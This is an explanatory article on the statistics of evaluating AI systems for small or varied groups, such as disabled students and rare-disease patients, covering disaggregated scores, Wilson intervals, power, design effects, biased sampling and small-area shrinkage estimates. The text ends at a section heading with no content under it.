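# Evaluating AI systems for small and varied groups when data is scarce

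## Why do ordinary benchmarks say little about small or varied groups?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a rule for marking the answers. Developers run an AI system on the cases and usually publish a single number, the share of answers that were correct. Buyers and regulators compare systems by that number, and many readers take it as a forecast of how well a system will work for them. The forecast is least reliable for people whom the test cases barely include and for people in groups too varied for one number to describe. Students with disabilities and patients with rare diseases face both problems.

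*New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the larger universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. A teacher choosing an AI reading tutor for a dyslexic pupil needs a narrower measure, the tutor's accuracy on the questions this pupil will ask. Published scores seldom help her judge that. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking the cases that are easiest to get.

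### What an average can hide

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. If a test set has 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B, a system that is right on every point from A and wrong on every point from B scores 90% overall.

The same arithmetic works for any group. Suppose the group makes up a share $x$ of the test set and the system scores $S_{\text{overall}}$. The group's score is lowest if every error the system made fell on its members, which gives

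$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S_{\text{overall}}}{x}.$$

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to a commercial product that reads chest X-rays. The product's sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom it flags) averaged 84% over 27 studies, and women made up 47% of the patients. Sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66% without changing the average. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, as Asian patients typically do in these datasets, it could be zero. These are worst cases, and they assume that a group's share of the sick patients equals its share of all patients, but they show how little an average constrains the result for a minority.

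Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. The usual procedure is to choose the groups, sort the test cases into them, compute the same metric for each group, and compare the results. For accuracy, the score of group $a$ is the number of its cases that the system got right, divided by $n_a$, the number of cases in the group. Statisticians call this a direct estimate because it uses only the group's own cases. With language models, the groups may also be kinds of task or segments of users, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) describe in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*.

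Few evaluators complete the procedure. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies of radiology products. Of these, 392 broke their patients down by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 reported both the results for such groups and the number of patients in them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic description of the study population for 95.5% of the devices it examined. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), earlier work has also paid little attention to breaking down public leaderboards of language models by group.

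Scores reported separately for each group can also mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal scores across groups are an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real-world disparities. If selection bias affected who is in the data, comparing the groups' scores may be invalid unless the evaluator states how the selection worked.

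### How quickly a large dataset runs out

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses hospital records of diabetes patients to test a system that refers high-risk patients to extra care after discharge. The evaluation set has 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, age band and ethnicity produces 32 subgroups. Eight of them have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

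Six patients may be too few to compute a score at all. One of the metrics in the study is the false negative rate, which is the share of the patients returning to hospital within 30 days whom the system had not referred. If none of the six returned, the rate is undefined.

Evaluators usually either drop such groups or merge them into a category such as "other". If they drop a group, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators found no problem or did not look. If they merge groups, the members of the merged category may have nothing in common except belonging to small groups. Merging also recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. If the six women join a pool of 60, the system can fail every one of them and still score 90% on the pool. Herlihy and colleagues propose a regression across related groups as an alternative to dropping or merging them.

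### Bias, variance and coverage

An invented example shows why six cases are a problem and what a better estimate would have to achieve. Suppose a system is right for 84% of all patients but only 70% of those in one small group. The evaluator does not know the 70% figure and has six test cases from the group.

With six patients, the direct estimate can take only seven values: 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% or 100%. If the evaluator repeatedly drew six new patients, the scores would average 70%, the true value, so the estimate has no *bias*, which is the gap between an estimator's long-run average and the truth. But any single score may be far from 70%. *Variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the scores from their long-run average. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 / 6 = 0.035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 19 percentage points. Variance is inversely proportional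 to the number of cases, so 25 patients would reduce the typical error to about 9 points.

The evaluator could instead ignore the six patients and report the overall 84% for the group. This estimate hardly varies from one draw to the next, because it is based on thousands of patients, but it has a bias of 14 points. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, equals squared bias plus variance. It is 0.035 for the direct estimate and 0.14², or about 0.020, for the overall average. The overall average has the lower error until the group has 11 cases. Yet it is useless for finding a failure, because using it assumes that the group fares as well as everyone else, which is false and is what the evaluator set out to check.

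It is good practice to report an estimate with an *interval*, a range around it that should contain the true value. *Coverage* is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated samples, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% interval. With the six cases in the example, the standard textbook formula's coverage is only about 87%. When all six answers are right, which happens about 12% of the time, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which misses the true value.

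More data reduces variance but not bias. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of chatbot conversations in which users had graded every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, since reviewers tend to hear more from dissatisfied users, and then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true average well under 95% of the time.

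### Too few test cases

Groups are small for different reasons, and disabled people are a small group only in datasets. WHO's *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, 16% of humanity, have a significant disability. If a test set has only a handful of them, its makers did not look for more. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that health benchmarks are similarly skewed toward a "standard adult", with the weakest evidence for children who need weight-based doses and older adults who have several illnesses and take many drugs.

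Recruitment works for such groups, given money and consent. When researchers tested commercial gender classifiers for the Gender Shades study, they found that women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard face datasets. They built a new dataset from the official photographs of six national parliaments, three in Africa and three in Europe. This let them show that error rates were higher for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Barocas and colleagues, who describe the study, add that later general-purpose datasets still underrepresented rare groups.

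Measuring performance separately for each group takes more patients than many evaluators expect. Walston and colleagues estimated that a study needs 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity separately for men and women, to within five percentage points at a target near 90%. Where one patient in ten has the disease, the study would need about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One published study of this kind had 1,232 patients in total.

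Other groups, such as people with rare diseases, are small everywhere. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) examined Orphanet, the international rare-disease database, and found that 84.5% of the diseases they analysed affect fewer than one person in a million. Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, used a later release, which has 2,610 diseases known only from individual case reports, with 99,795 patients worldwide, or about 38 per disease. For some diseases, according to *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*, the literature contains only one case. Recruiting more widely will not find a thousand patients with a disease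 that only 38 people are known to have.

Diseases with few patients are also less well understood. The model in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) covers 5,877 diseases, but nearly 2,000 more are missing from its training data because nobody has recorded their symptoms.

Some categories of disabled students are large enough to sample easily, while others are very small. The Advocacy Institute's *Number of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million* counts 8,194,424 Americans aged 3 to 21 who qualified for special education in 2024 under the federal disability education law, across 13 categories. A third of those of school age have a specific learning disability such as dyslexia, according to Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Tops 8 Million Nationwide* (2026), so an evaluator can find as many of them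 as the budget allows. But only 1,590 of the 7.1 million students served in 2018–19 were deaf-blind, according to the *Digest of Education Statistics* (2019) from NCES, the federal education statistics office. A random sample of 5,000 special-education students would therefore contain about one. North Dakota counted four deaf-blind students in December 2025, compared with 2,388 students with autism.

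Within a single school, nearly every category of students is tiny. In IRIS Center's *Understand Challenges When Comparing Data*, a training module for school leaders, the special-education researcher Victor Nolet describes a school where only ten or fifteen students with disabilities take the state test. In a group of twelve, the pass rate rises by eight points if one student who failed last year passes this year, and it may change by as much if one family leaves the school.

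### Members too unlike one another

Even with thousands of test cases, a group's average can describe few of its members. NCES's *Students With Disabilities* (2024) reports that 74% of the American special-education students who left school in 2021–22 did so with a regular diploma. The figure was 84% for students with hearing impairments and 40% for students with multiple disabilities. Similarly, 89% of students with speech or language impairments spend at least four-fifths of the school day in general classes, compared with 16% of those with multiple disabilities. An AI tutor's average score over "students with disabilities" would depend mostly on how many students with each type of disability the evaluator enrolled.

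The membership of a group also changes over time. According to Nolet's module, when the strongest students in special education move into general classes and the weakest students in general classes move into special education, the special-education average seems not to improve, even if the teaching was effective.

Some of the variety within a group comes from people's surroundings. On the social model of disability, people are disabled by environments designed without them in mind, not by a diagnosis alone, so the same blind student may be disabled by one piece of software and not by another. The WHO's *Disability and health* takes a middle position, that disability results from the interaction of a health condition with personal and environmental factors. On either account, a diagnostic label leaves much about a person's needs unspecified. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) notes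 that two Deaf people may need quite different kinds of access.

Rare diseases are, if anything, more varied. There are some 6,000 to 7,000 of them, with causes ranging from genes to infections. They also differ in frequency. Of the 3,728 diseases in the South African estimate, 404 account for 98% of the patients. A diagnostic system that was always right about those 404 and always wrong about the rest would score 98% averaged over patients but 11% averaged over diseases. Both figures are correct, but publishing only the first would hide the system's failure on the other 3,324 diseases.

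Dividing people by finer labels does not always reveal the groups a model serves badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared the usual demographic groups with subgroups discovered in the data, for a model that detects enlarged hearts. Among the recorded groups, the largest gap was for Black patients, for whom accuracy was 0.03 below average. One discovered subgroup had an accuracy gap of 0.26, because the model strongly tended to label its members' hearts as enlarged. Searching for badly served groups will turn up some by chance, and only that subgroup's gap was statistically significant on a measure that does not depend on how common the condition is. Still, one confirmed gap of that size is a good reason to doubt that a model works equally well for everyone who shares a label.

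Dividing a varied group until its members resemble one another leaves fewer cases in each part, so the results become less misleading but noisier. Recruiting more people helps a lot when a group is merely missing from the data, but it doesn't help when the category is badly drawn. Adding ten thousand students with disabilities, for example, would make their average more precise but no more representative.

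### No agreed standard of a good answer

A benchmark can score an answer only if someone knows the correct one, and for many rare-disease patients nobody does. Malherbe and colleagues report that an accurate diagnosis takes more than five years on average, that it often comes after several wrong ones, and that many patients never get one. A diagnostic benchmark can include only patients with a settled diagnosis, so it leaves out the undiagnosed patients who most need the system. The paper on the specialized reasoning model's trial acknowledges a related limit, since the patient data came from leading hospitals and represent only the last stage of a much longer search. Treatment advice is even harder to score. Only 5% of rare diseases have a treatment approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and for the others there may be no accepted recommendation to compare with the system's.

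With disabled students, the problem is more often disagreement about what would be good for the student than missing knowledge. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) includes 223 multiple-choice questions on teaching students with special needs. One describes Rodrigo, a restless preschooler at a special language school who leaves his seat and hides his classmates' supplies, and offers four options: social, health, cognitive and emotional. A question like this can test whether a model knows what a teacher's examination expects, but not whether the model's advice would help Rodrigo, or whether he, his parents and his teacher would agree on what help means. In the DisaBench study, even raters who shared the experience of disability often disagreed about which chatbot answers were harmful. Adding more raters would measure that disagreement more exactly but would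 not remove it.

Researchers have developed methods for each difficulty. Small-area estimation, which comes from survey statistics, makes a small group's score more stable by drawing on data from other groups. In single-case designs, evaluators measure one person many times, with and without the tool, and compare the results, so they don't need a group average. Participatory evaluation lets the people affected help decide what evaluators test and what counts as a failure.

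## What can a handful of test cases show?

With few cases, the interval around a group's score depends heavily on the formula used to compute it. The textbook interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a score $\hat p$ on $n$ cases is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If a system gets 8 of 10 cases right, this interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. If the system gets every case right, the interval has no width.

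### The Wilson interval

The textbook formula fails because it estimates the noise from the observed score, which is itself noisy. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed working from the true accuracy instead. His interval contains every accuracy $p$ for which the observed score would be within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

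Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 8 correct answers out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. Its centre is 72%, below the observed 80%, because the formula shifts the centre toward 50% when samples are small. When every answer is correct, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, with $z = 1.96$, which gives 61% for 6 out of 6.

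| Right answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% to 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 25 | 64% to 96% | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 84% |

The first row comes from a real study. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* tested a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. Of the 97 patients in the validation set, four were 40 or older, and the model was right about all four. None of the four had responded to the drug, so the test doesn't show whether the model can identify patients in that age group whom the drug helps. The researchers drew no conclusion about such small groups.

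In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the formulas by simulation. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 test sets for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. Even at 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval performed well at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. For a score of 6 out of 6, this Bayesian interval runs from 59% to almost 100%. These coverage rates are averages over all possible accuracies, and the Wilson interval can fall somewhat short of 95% at particular ones. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) also found coverage close to 95% for Wilson intervals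 on groups of questions sampled from real benchmarks.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does poorly here. It draws new samples, with replacement, from the cases the evaluator already has and measures how much the score varies across those samples. If the system gets all six cases right, every new sample also scores six out of six, so the interval again has no width. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested several versions of the bootstrap and advises against using it for intervals with fewer than 100 cases.

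### What a clean record allows

A small group can easily produce a test with no failures at all. If the system's true failure rate is $f$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that the evaluator cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

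If a system passes all 30 test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, with 95% confidence. (The 95% Wilson interval gives 11% because it leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.) With six cases and no failures, the upper limit is 39%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 cases without a failure.

Thirty cases are thus enough to rule out a fault that affects a quarter of a group's members, but far too few to rule out harm to one in fifty. For the rarest diseases, the number of patients limits the size of the test. A disease known only from case reports has about 38 recorded patients on average, and a system that made no mistakes on any of them could still fail up to 7.6% of future patients.

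### The cost of detecting a gap

Evaluators usually want to know whether a system serves one group worse than another. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to two separate groups of people with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of cases needed in each group is

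$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For the usual 5% false-alarm rate, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% then takes $7.85 \times (0.09+0.16)/0.01$, or about 200 cases per group. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680.

A huge comparison group helps only up to a point. Even if the evaluator knew the majority's 90% accuracy exactly, they would still need about 126 cases from the small group. North Dakota has four deaf-blind students. With ten cases in each group and 90% accuracy in the comparison group, the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is about 51 percentage points.

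In very small groups, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be to count as significant at each group size. Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants, and all four applicants from some group are rejected. That would happen by chance one time in sixteen, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If a fifth applicant from the group were also rejected, the probability would fall to about 3%, and the result would be significant.

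Many audits are less able to detect gaps between groups than their sample sizes suggest. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records with known gaps. It detected a five-point gap in error rates 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. The audit needs so many patients because the rate of missed cases depends only on those who have the disease. The typical subgroup in their benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest had 30. When an audit of such small groups finds no gap, there may be none, or the groups may be too small to reveal it, and the audit's output looks the same either way.

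### Comparing the same request with one detail changed

Some of the noise in a comparison comes from the cases themselves, since one group may happen to have harder questions. A paired design removes much of this noise. The evaluator gives the system each request twice with one detail changed, for example once from a pupil who mentions being deaf and once from a pupil who does not. For the two scores $A$ and $B$ on the same request,

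$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive when requests that are hard in one version are also hard in the other. The more closely the difficulties match, the less noise remains in the difference.

Suppose again that accuracy is 90% without the detail and 80% with it. Let $b$ be the share of requests that the system gets right only without the detail and $c$ the share that it gets right only with it. The variance of the difference is $b+c-(b-c)^2$. If $b$ is 12% and $c$ is 2%, the variance is 0.13, compared with 0.25 for two separate groups, and the evaluator needs about 100 pairs instead of 200 cases per group. If mentioning deafness never corrects a wrong answer, about 70 pairs are enough.

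The usual test for such data, McNemar's, uses only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If 12 of 100 pairs got worse and 2 got better, the test calculates the chance that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 1%. For small samples, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the exact split observed.

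Evaluators can test how a system responds to disability without recruiting disabled people by pairing prompts that differ only in whether they mention a disability, as the AccessEval benchmark does. The main weakness is that this measures only the effect of the mention. A real deaf pupil, whose first language may be a sign language, might word the whole request differently, so a system could pass every paired test and still misunderstand what deaf pupils write.

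### How many cases are enough?

Published minimum sizes differ by a factor of more than sixty because they serve different purposes. Arawjo's software, evalstats, refuses to report any statistics below 15 cases, a cutoff that he describes as only loosely based on his simulations. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which examines the reproducibility of fairness audits, included a group only if it had at least 100 records. To compare error rates, it also required at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, since his example of detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969. (That example slightly overstates the variance. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the answer is about 730.)

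None of these numbers guarantees a precise result. If a model finds 27 of a group's 30 sick patients, its sensitivity is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 97%. A minimum for the whole dataset guarantees even less for small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a kidney injury prediction model, for which a standard tool recommends at least 511 patients for development. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

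Official guidance does not set a number of test cases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, notes that the number of test items affects statistical power and that evaluators can assess this with a power analysis. A draft NIST guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov.

A fixed cutoff also brings back the problem of dropped groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting each group's count, its interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the data do not establish a gap, the evaluator should call the group unresolved, rather than fairly treated, and look for other evidence, such as how the system reaches its decisions. This is more useful than a cutoff because readers can see which groups still need testing.

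Intervals also show which conclusions are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether the gaps between groups got the same pass-or-fail verdict against a limit of 0.05. In one set of comparisons, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the original interval had included the limit and in none of the 43 where it had not.

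### Twenty tasks from one pupil are not twenty pupils

The threshold of 30 in *Same Model, Different People* counted hospital stays. In the diabetes data, two of the smallest groups that met it had 43 readmissions from 38 patients and 31 readmissions from 24 patients. The second group would have been too small if the threshold had counted patients.

The difference matters because results from the same person tend to be alike. If a speech recogniser misunderstands one sentence from a pupil with a stammer, it will probably misunderstand the next. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the correlation between two results from the same person. When each person contributes $m$ tasks, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor called the *design effect*:

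$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose six pupils do 20 tasks each, and the correlation between results from the same pupil, $\rho$, is 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 120 results carry as much information as $120/6.7$, or about 18, independent cases. If the system gets 80% of the tasks right, the 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 86% when all 120 results are treated as independent, but about 57% to 92% with 18 cases. Adding more tasks hardly helps, because six pupils can never provide the equivalent of more than $6/\rho = 20$ independent cases. Testing six more pupils on 20 tasks each would double the effective number of cases to about 36.

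Miller found effects of this size in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so the benchmark gives about as much information as roughly 1,000 independent questions.

Even the corrected interval is rough, because six people give a poor estimate of $\rho$. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for grouped data did not reach the intended coverage on small samples, and only a Bayesian model that represented the grouping did.

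Rerunning the system on the same questions adds even less than asking the same pupil for more work. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers reduces that variation but doesn't add questions. In Miller's example, in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that the benefit of reruns depends on the task. A set of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. On the table problems, their results were more consistent on any one question but varied more between questions, so reruns would help less there.

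Many results from a few people are still useful if the question is about those people. Twenty tasks from one pupil provide a good deal of evidence about how well the tool works for her. Single-case designs rely on this kind of evidence.

### False alarms and the worst-looking group

An evaluator who tests many groups separately will find some gaps by chance. Even if no group is actually worse off, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and $G$ independent tests have a $1-0.95^G$ chance of at least one. That chance would be 49% for the 13 categories of American special education and 81% for the 32 subgroups of diabetes patients that Herlihy and colleagues formed.

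The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each group at a level of $0.05/G$. With 32 groups, telling 90% from 80% would then take about 400 cases per group, twice as many as without the correction. Arawjo considers it too strict when the comparisons share test cases and, if there are at least 30 cases, recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for the overlap.

Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. For each group, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real gap, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. She then finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is no larger than $0.05k/G$, where $G$ is the number of groups, and flags the first $k$ groups. With 32 groups, the limit is 0.0016 for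 the smallest p-value, 0.0031 for the next, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

False alarms can do harm if developers act on them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that training a model to close every observed gap can make it less accurate for the sake of correcting gaps that are only noise. The paper proposes counting only the part of a gap that noise cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the near end of the interval. A 15-point gap with an interval from 3 to 27 would count as 3 points. A 20-point gap with an interval from −5 to 45 would count as zero, although the true gap may be larger.

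Evaluators tend to look first at the group with the lowest score, which is also the group most likely to have been unlucky. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for all 32 groups, and each group has 10 test cases. About two times in three, at least one group will score 50% or lower. If the evaluator tests that group again with new people, its expected score is 80%. When groups do differ, the lowest score usually reflects both worse service and bad luck, so it tends to rise on retesting but stay below the average. Shrinkage includes this expected change in the initial estimate.

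A second test should use people who were not in the first. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* found that its group of patients over 50 was too small to support stable conclusions from any single split of the data into training and test sets, and it recommends repeating the analysis with several splits. Repeating the analysis exposes unstable results with little extra work. But every repetition uses the same few patients, so if they are unusual, every repetition will be misleading in the same way.

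### How the cases were chosen

All these formulas assume a *probability sample*, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Benchmark makers can easily arrange this, but reviewers of a system already in use often work from complaints and flagged conversations.

When Kawano and colleagues drew biased samples of chatbot conversations, a small distortion was enough to keep the averages wrong however large the samples grew. They used PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, of responses from 21 language models. They divided it into 63 groups by model and type of conversation, and drew 100 samples at each size. Users gave an average of 81.7 to the responses they chose to continue with and 54.1 to the others. A chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to enter a sample as a rejected one.

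In samples of 5% of the ratings, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was sampled was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was typical of online surveys that people volunteer for. Even so, the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

When a sample is biased, adding more labels can make the interval around its average miss the true average. As a simplified example, suppose half of all responses were chosen ones, so that the true average is 67.9. If chosen responses made up only 35% of the biased sample, its average would be about 63.8 at any sample size. With few labels, an interval of 8 points on either side would still contain the true average, but with many labels the interval might shrink to 2 points on either side and miss it.

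Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many AI ones, does not remove the bias, because the human labels come from the same biased sample. The AI judge in this study could not have revealed the bias either, because its scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28.

If the evaluator knows each case's chance of selection, she can correct for unequal chances by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance. In the PRISM example, each chosen response would count 1.85 times as much as a rejected one. Weighting also lets her over-sample a small group on purpose. For example, she can draw 100 deaf pupils and 100 hearing pupils at random from a school district's records, score each group separately, and use weights only when she combines the groups.

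When the people tested are volunteers from a patient organisation, or pupils whose parents replied to an email, nobody knows how likely each person was to be included. The evaluator then has to make an assumption about who came forward, and Kawano and colleagues point out that the labelled cases alone are not enough to check it.

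## Can results from other groups improve the estimate?

Results from other groups can often improve the estimate, provided the evaluator knows something that predicts how the groups will differ. When a group has only six or ten test cases, the system's results on other groups are further evidence about its true score on that one. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give that evidence. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades under the name small-area estimation, and AI evaluators have recently adopted their methods.

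### Small places in large surveys

A health ministry may plan services by district but rely on a national survey that reached only a few families in some districts. *Areal Disaggregation* (Wu, Lindgren and Hanson, 2026) describes three ways to estimate a quantity such as each district's fertility rate. The *direct estimate* uses only the survey-weighted answers from that district. An *area-level model* starts from the direct estimates and pulls each one toward a value that a regression predicts from facts about the district, such as census figures. A *unit-level model* fits one model to the individual answers, or to small clusters of them, instead of to district averages.

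Direct estimates need almost no assumptions but are very noisy where few people answered. Area-level models still need usable direct estimates, so they are limited when data are very sparse. Unit-level models are more flexible with sparse data, but they do not use the survey weights directly. So if the survey over-sampled towns, and town families differ from rural ones, the results will be biased unless the model accounts for that difference.

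Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard area-level model in 1979, in a paper on estimating incomes in small places. To use it for AI, an evaluator treats each group as a district and each test case as a person interviewed. In place of census data, the evaluator may have earlier systems' results on each question or an AI judge's mark for every answer.

### The weight on a group's own result

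The Fay–Herriot model has two levels:

$$z_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, d_i)$$

$$\theta_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The upper line describes the noise in the test. $\theta_i$ is the true score of group $i$, $z_i$ is its direct estimate, and $e_i$ is the error from testing only a few cases. The variance of that error is $d_i$, which is about $p(1-p)/n$ for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cases.

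The lower line describes how the groups differ. The vector $x_i$ lists what the evaluator knows about group $i$, and the coefficients $\beta$ are the same for all groups. Their product $x_i^{\top}\beta$ is the group's predicted score. The term $v_i$ is the difference between the group's true score and that prediction, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $v_i$. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, true scores typically lie about 10 percentage points from their predictions.

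The model's estimate is a weighted average of the group's own result and the prediction:

$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,x_i^{\top}\beta, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}.$$

This weight minimizes the mean squared error. The direct estimate has error variance $d$, and the prediction has error variance $\sigma^2$. Since the two errors are uncorrelated, a mixture that puts weight $\gamma$ on the direct estimate and $1-\gamma$ on the prediction has a mean squared error of $\gamma^2 d + (1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2$. The minimum is at $\gamma = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+d)$, where the error equals $\sigma^2 d/(\sigma^2+d)$, which is smaller than both $d$ and $\sigma^2$.

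Suppose a system scores 50% on 10 cases from one group, while the other groups' results predict 80%, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.01. The variance $d$ is $0.5 \times 0.5/10 = 0.025$, so $\gamma$ is $0.01/0.035$, or 0.29. The estimate is $0.29 \times 50 + 0.71 \times 80$, about 71%. If the group had scored 50% on more cases, its own result would count for more:

| Cases from the group | Variance $d$ | Weight $\gamma$ | Estimate |
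|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 65% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 200 | 0.00125 | 0.89 | 53% |

This is called shrinkage, and it moves noisier group results further toward the prediction. With 10 cases, the typical error falls from 16 points to about 8. The 95% interval is 55% to 88%, compared with 24% to 76% for the Wilson interval from the group's own cases.

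These gains are averages over many groups that fit the model, but a particular group may not fit it. If this system were right only half the time for this group, repeating the ten-case test would give estimates that averaged about 71%, and the model's interval in the example excludes 50%.

The simplest version of the model has no $x_i$ and pulls every group toward a common average. It resembles a method that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. They showed that with three or more groups and normal errors of known size, shrinking the direct estimates gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true scores are. This guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate for a particular group may become less accurate. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) builds on this result.

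### Where the two variances come from

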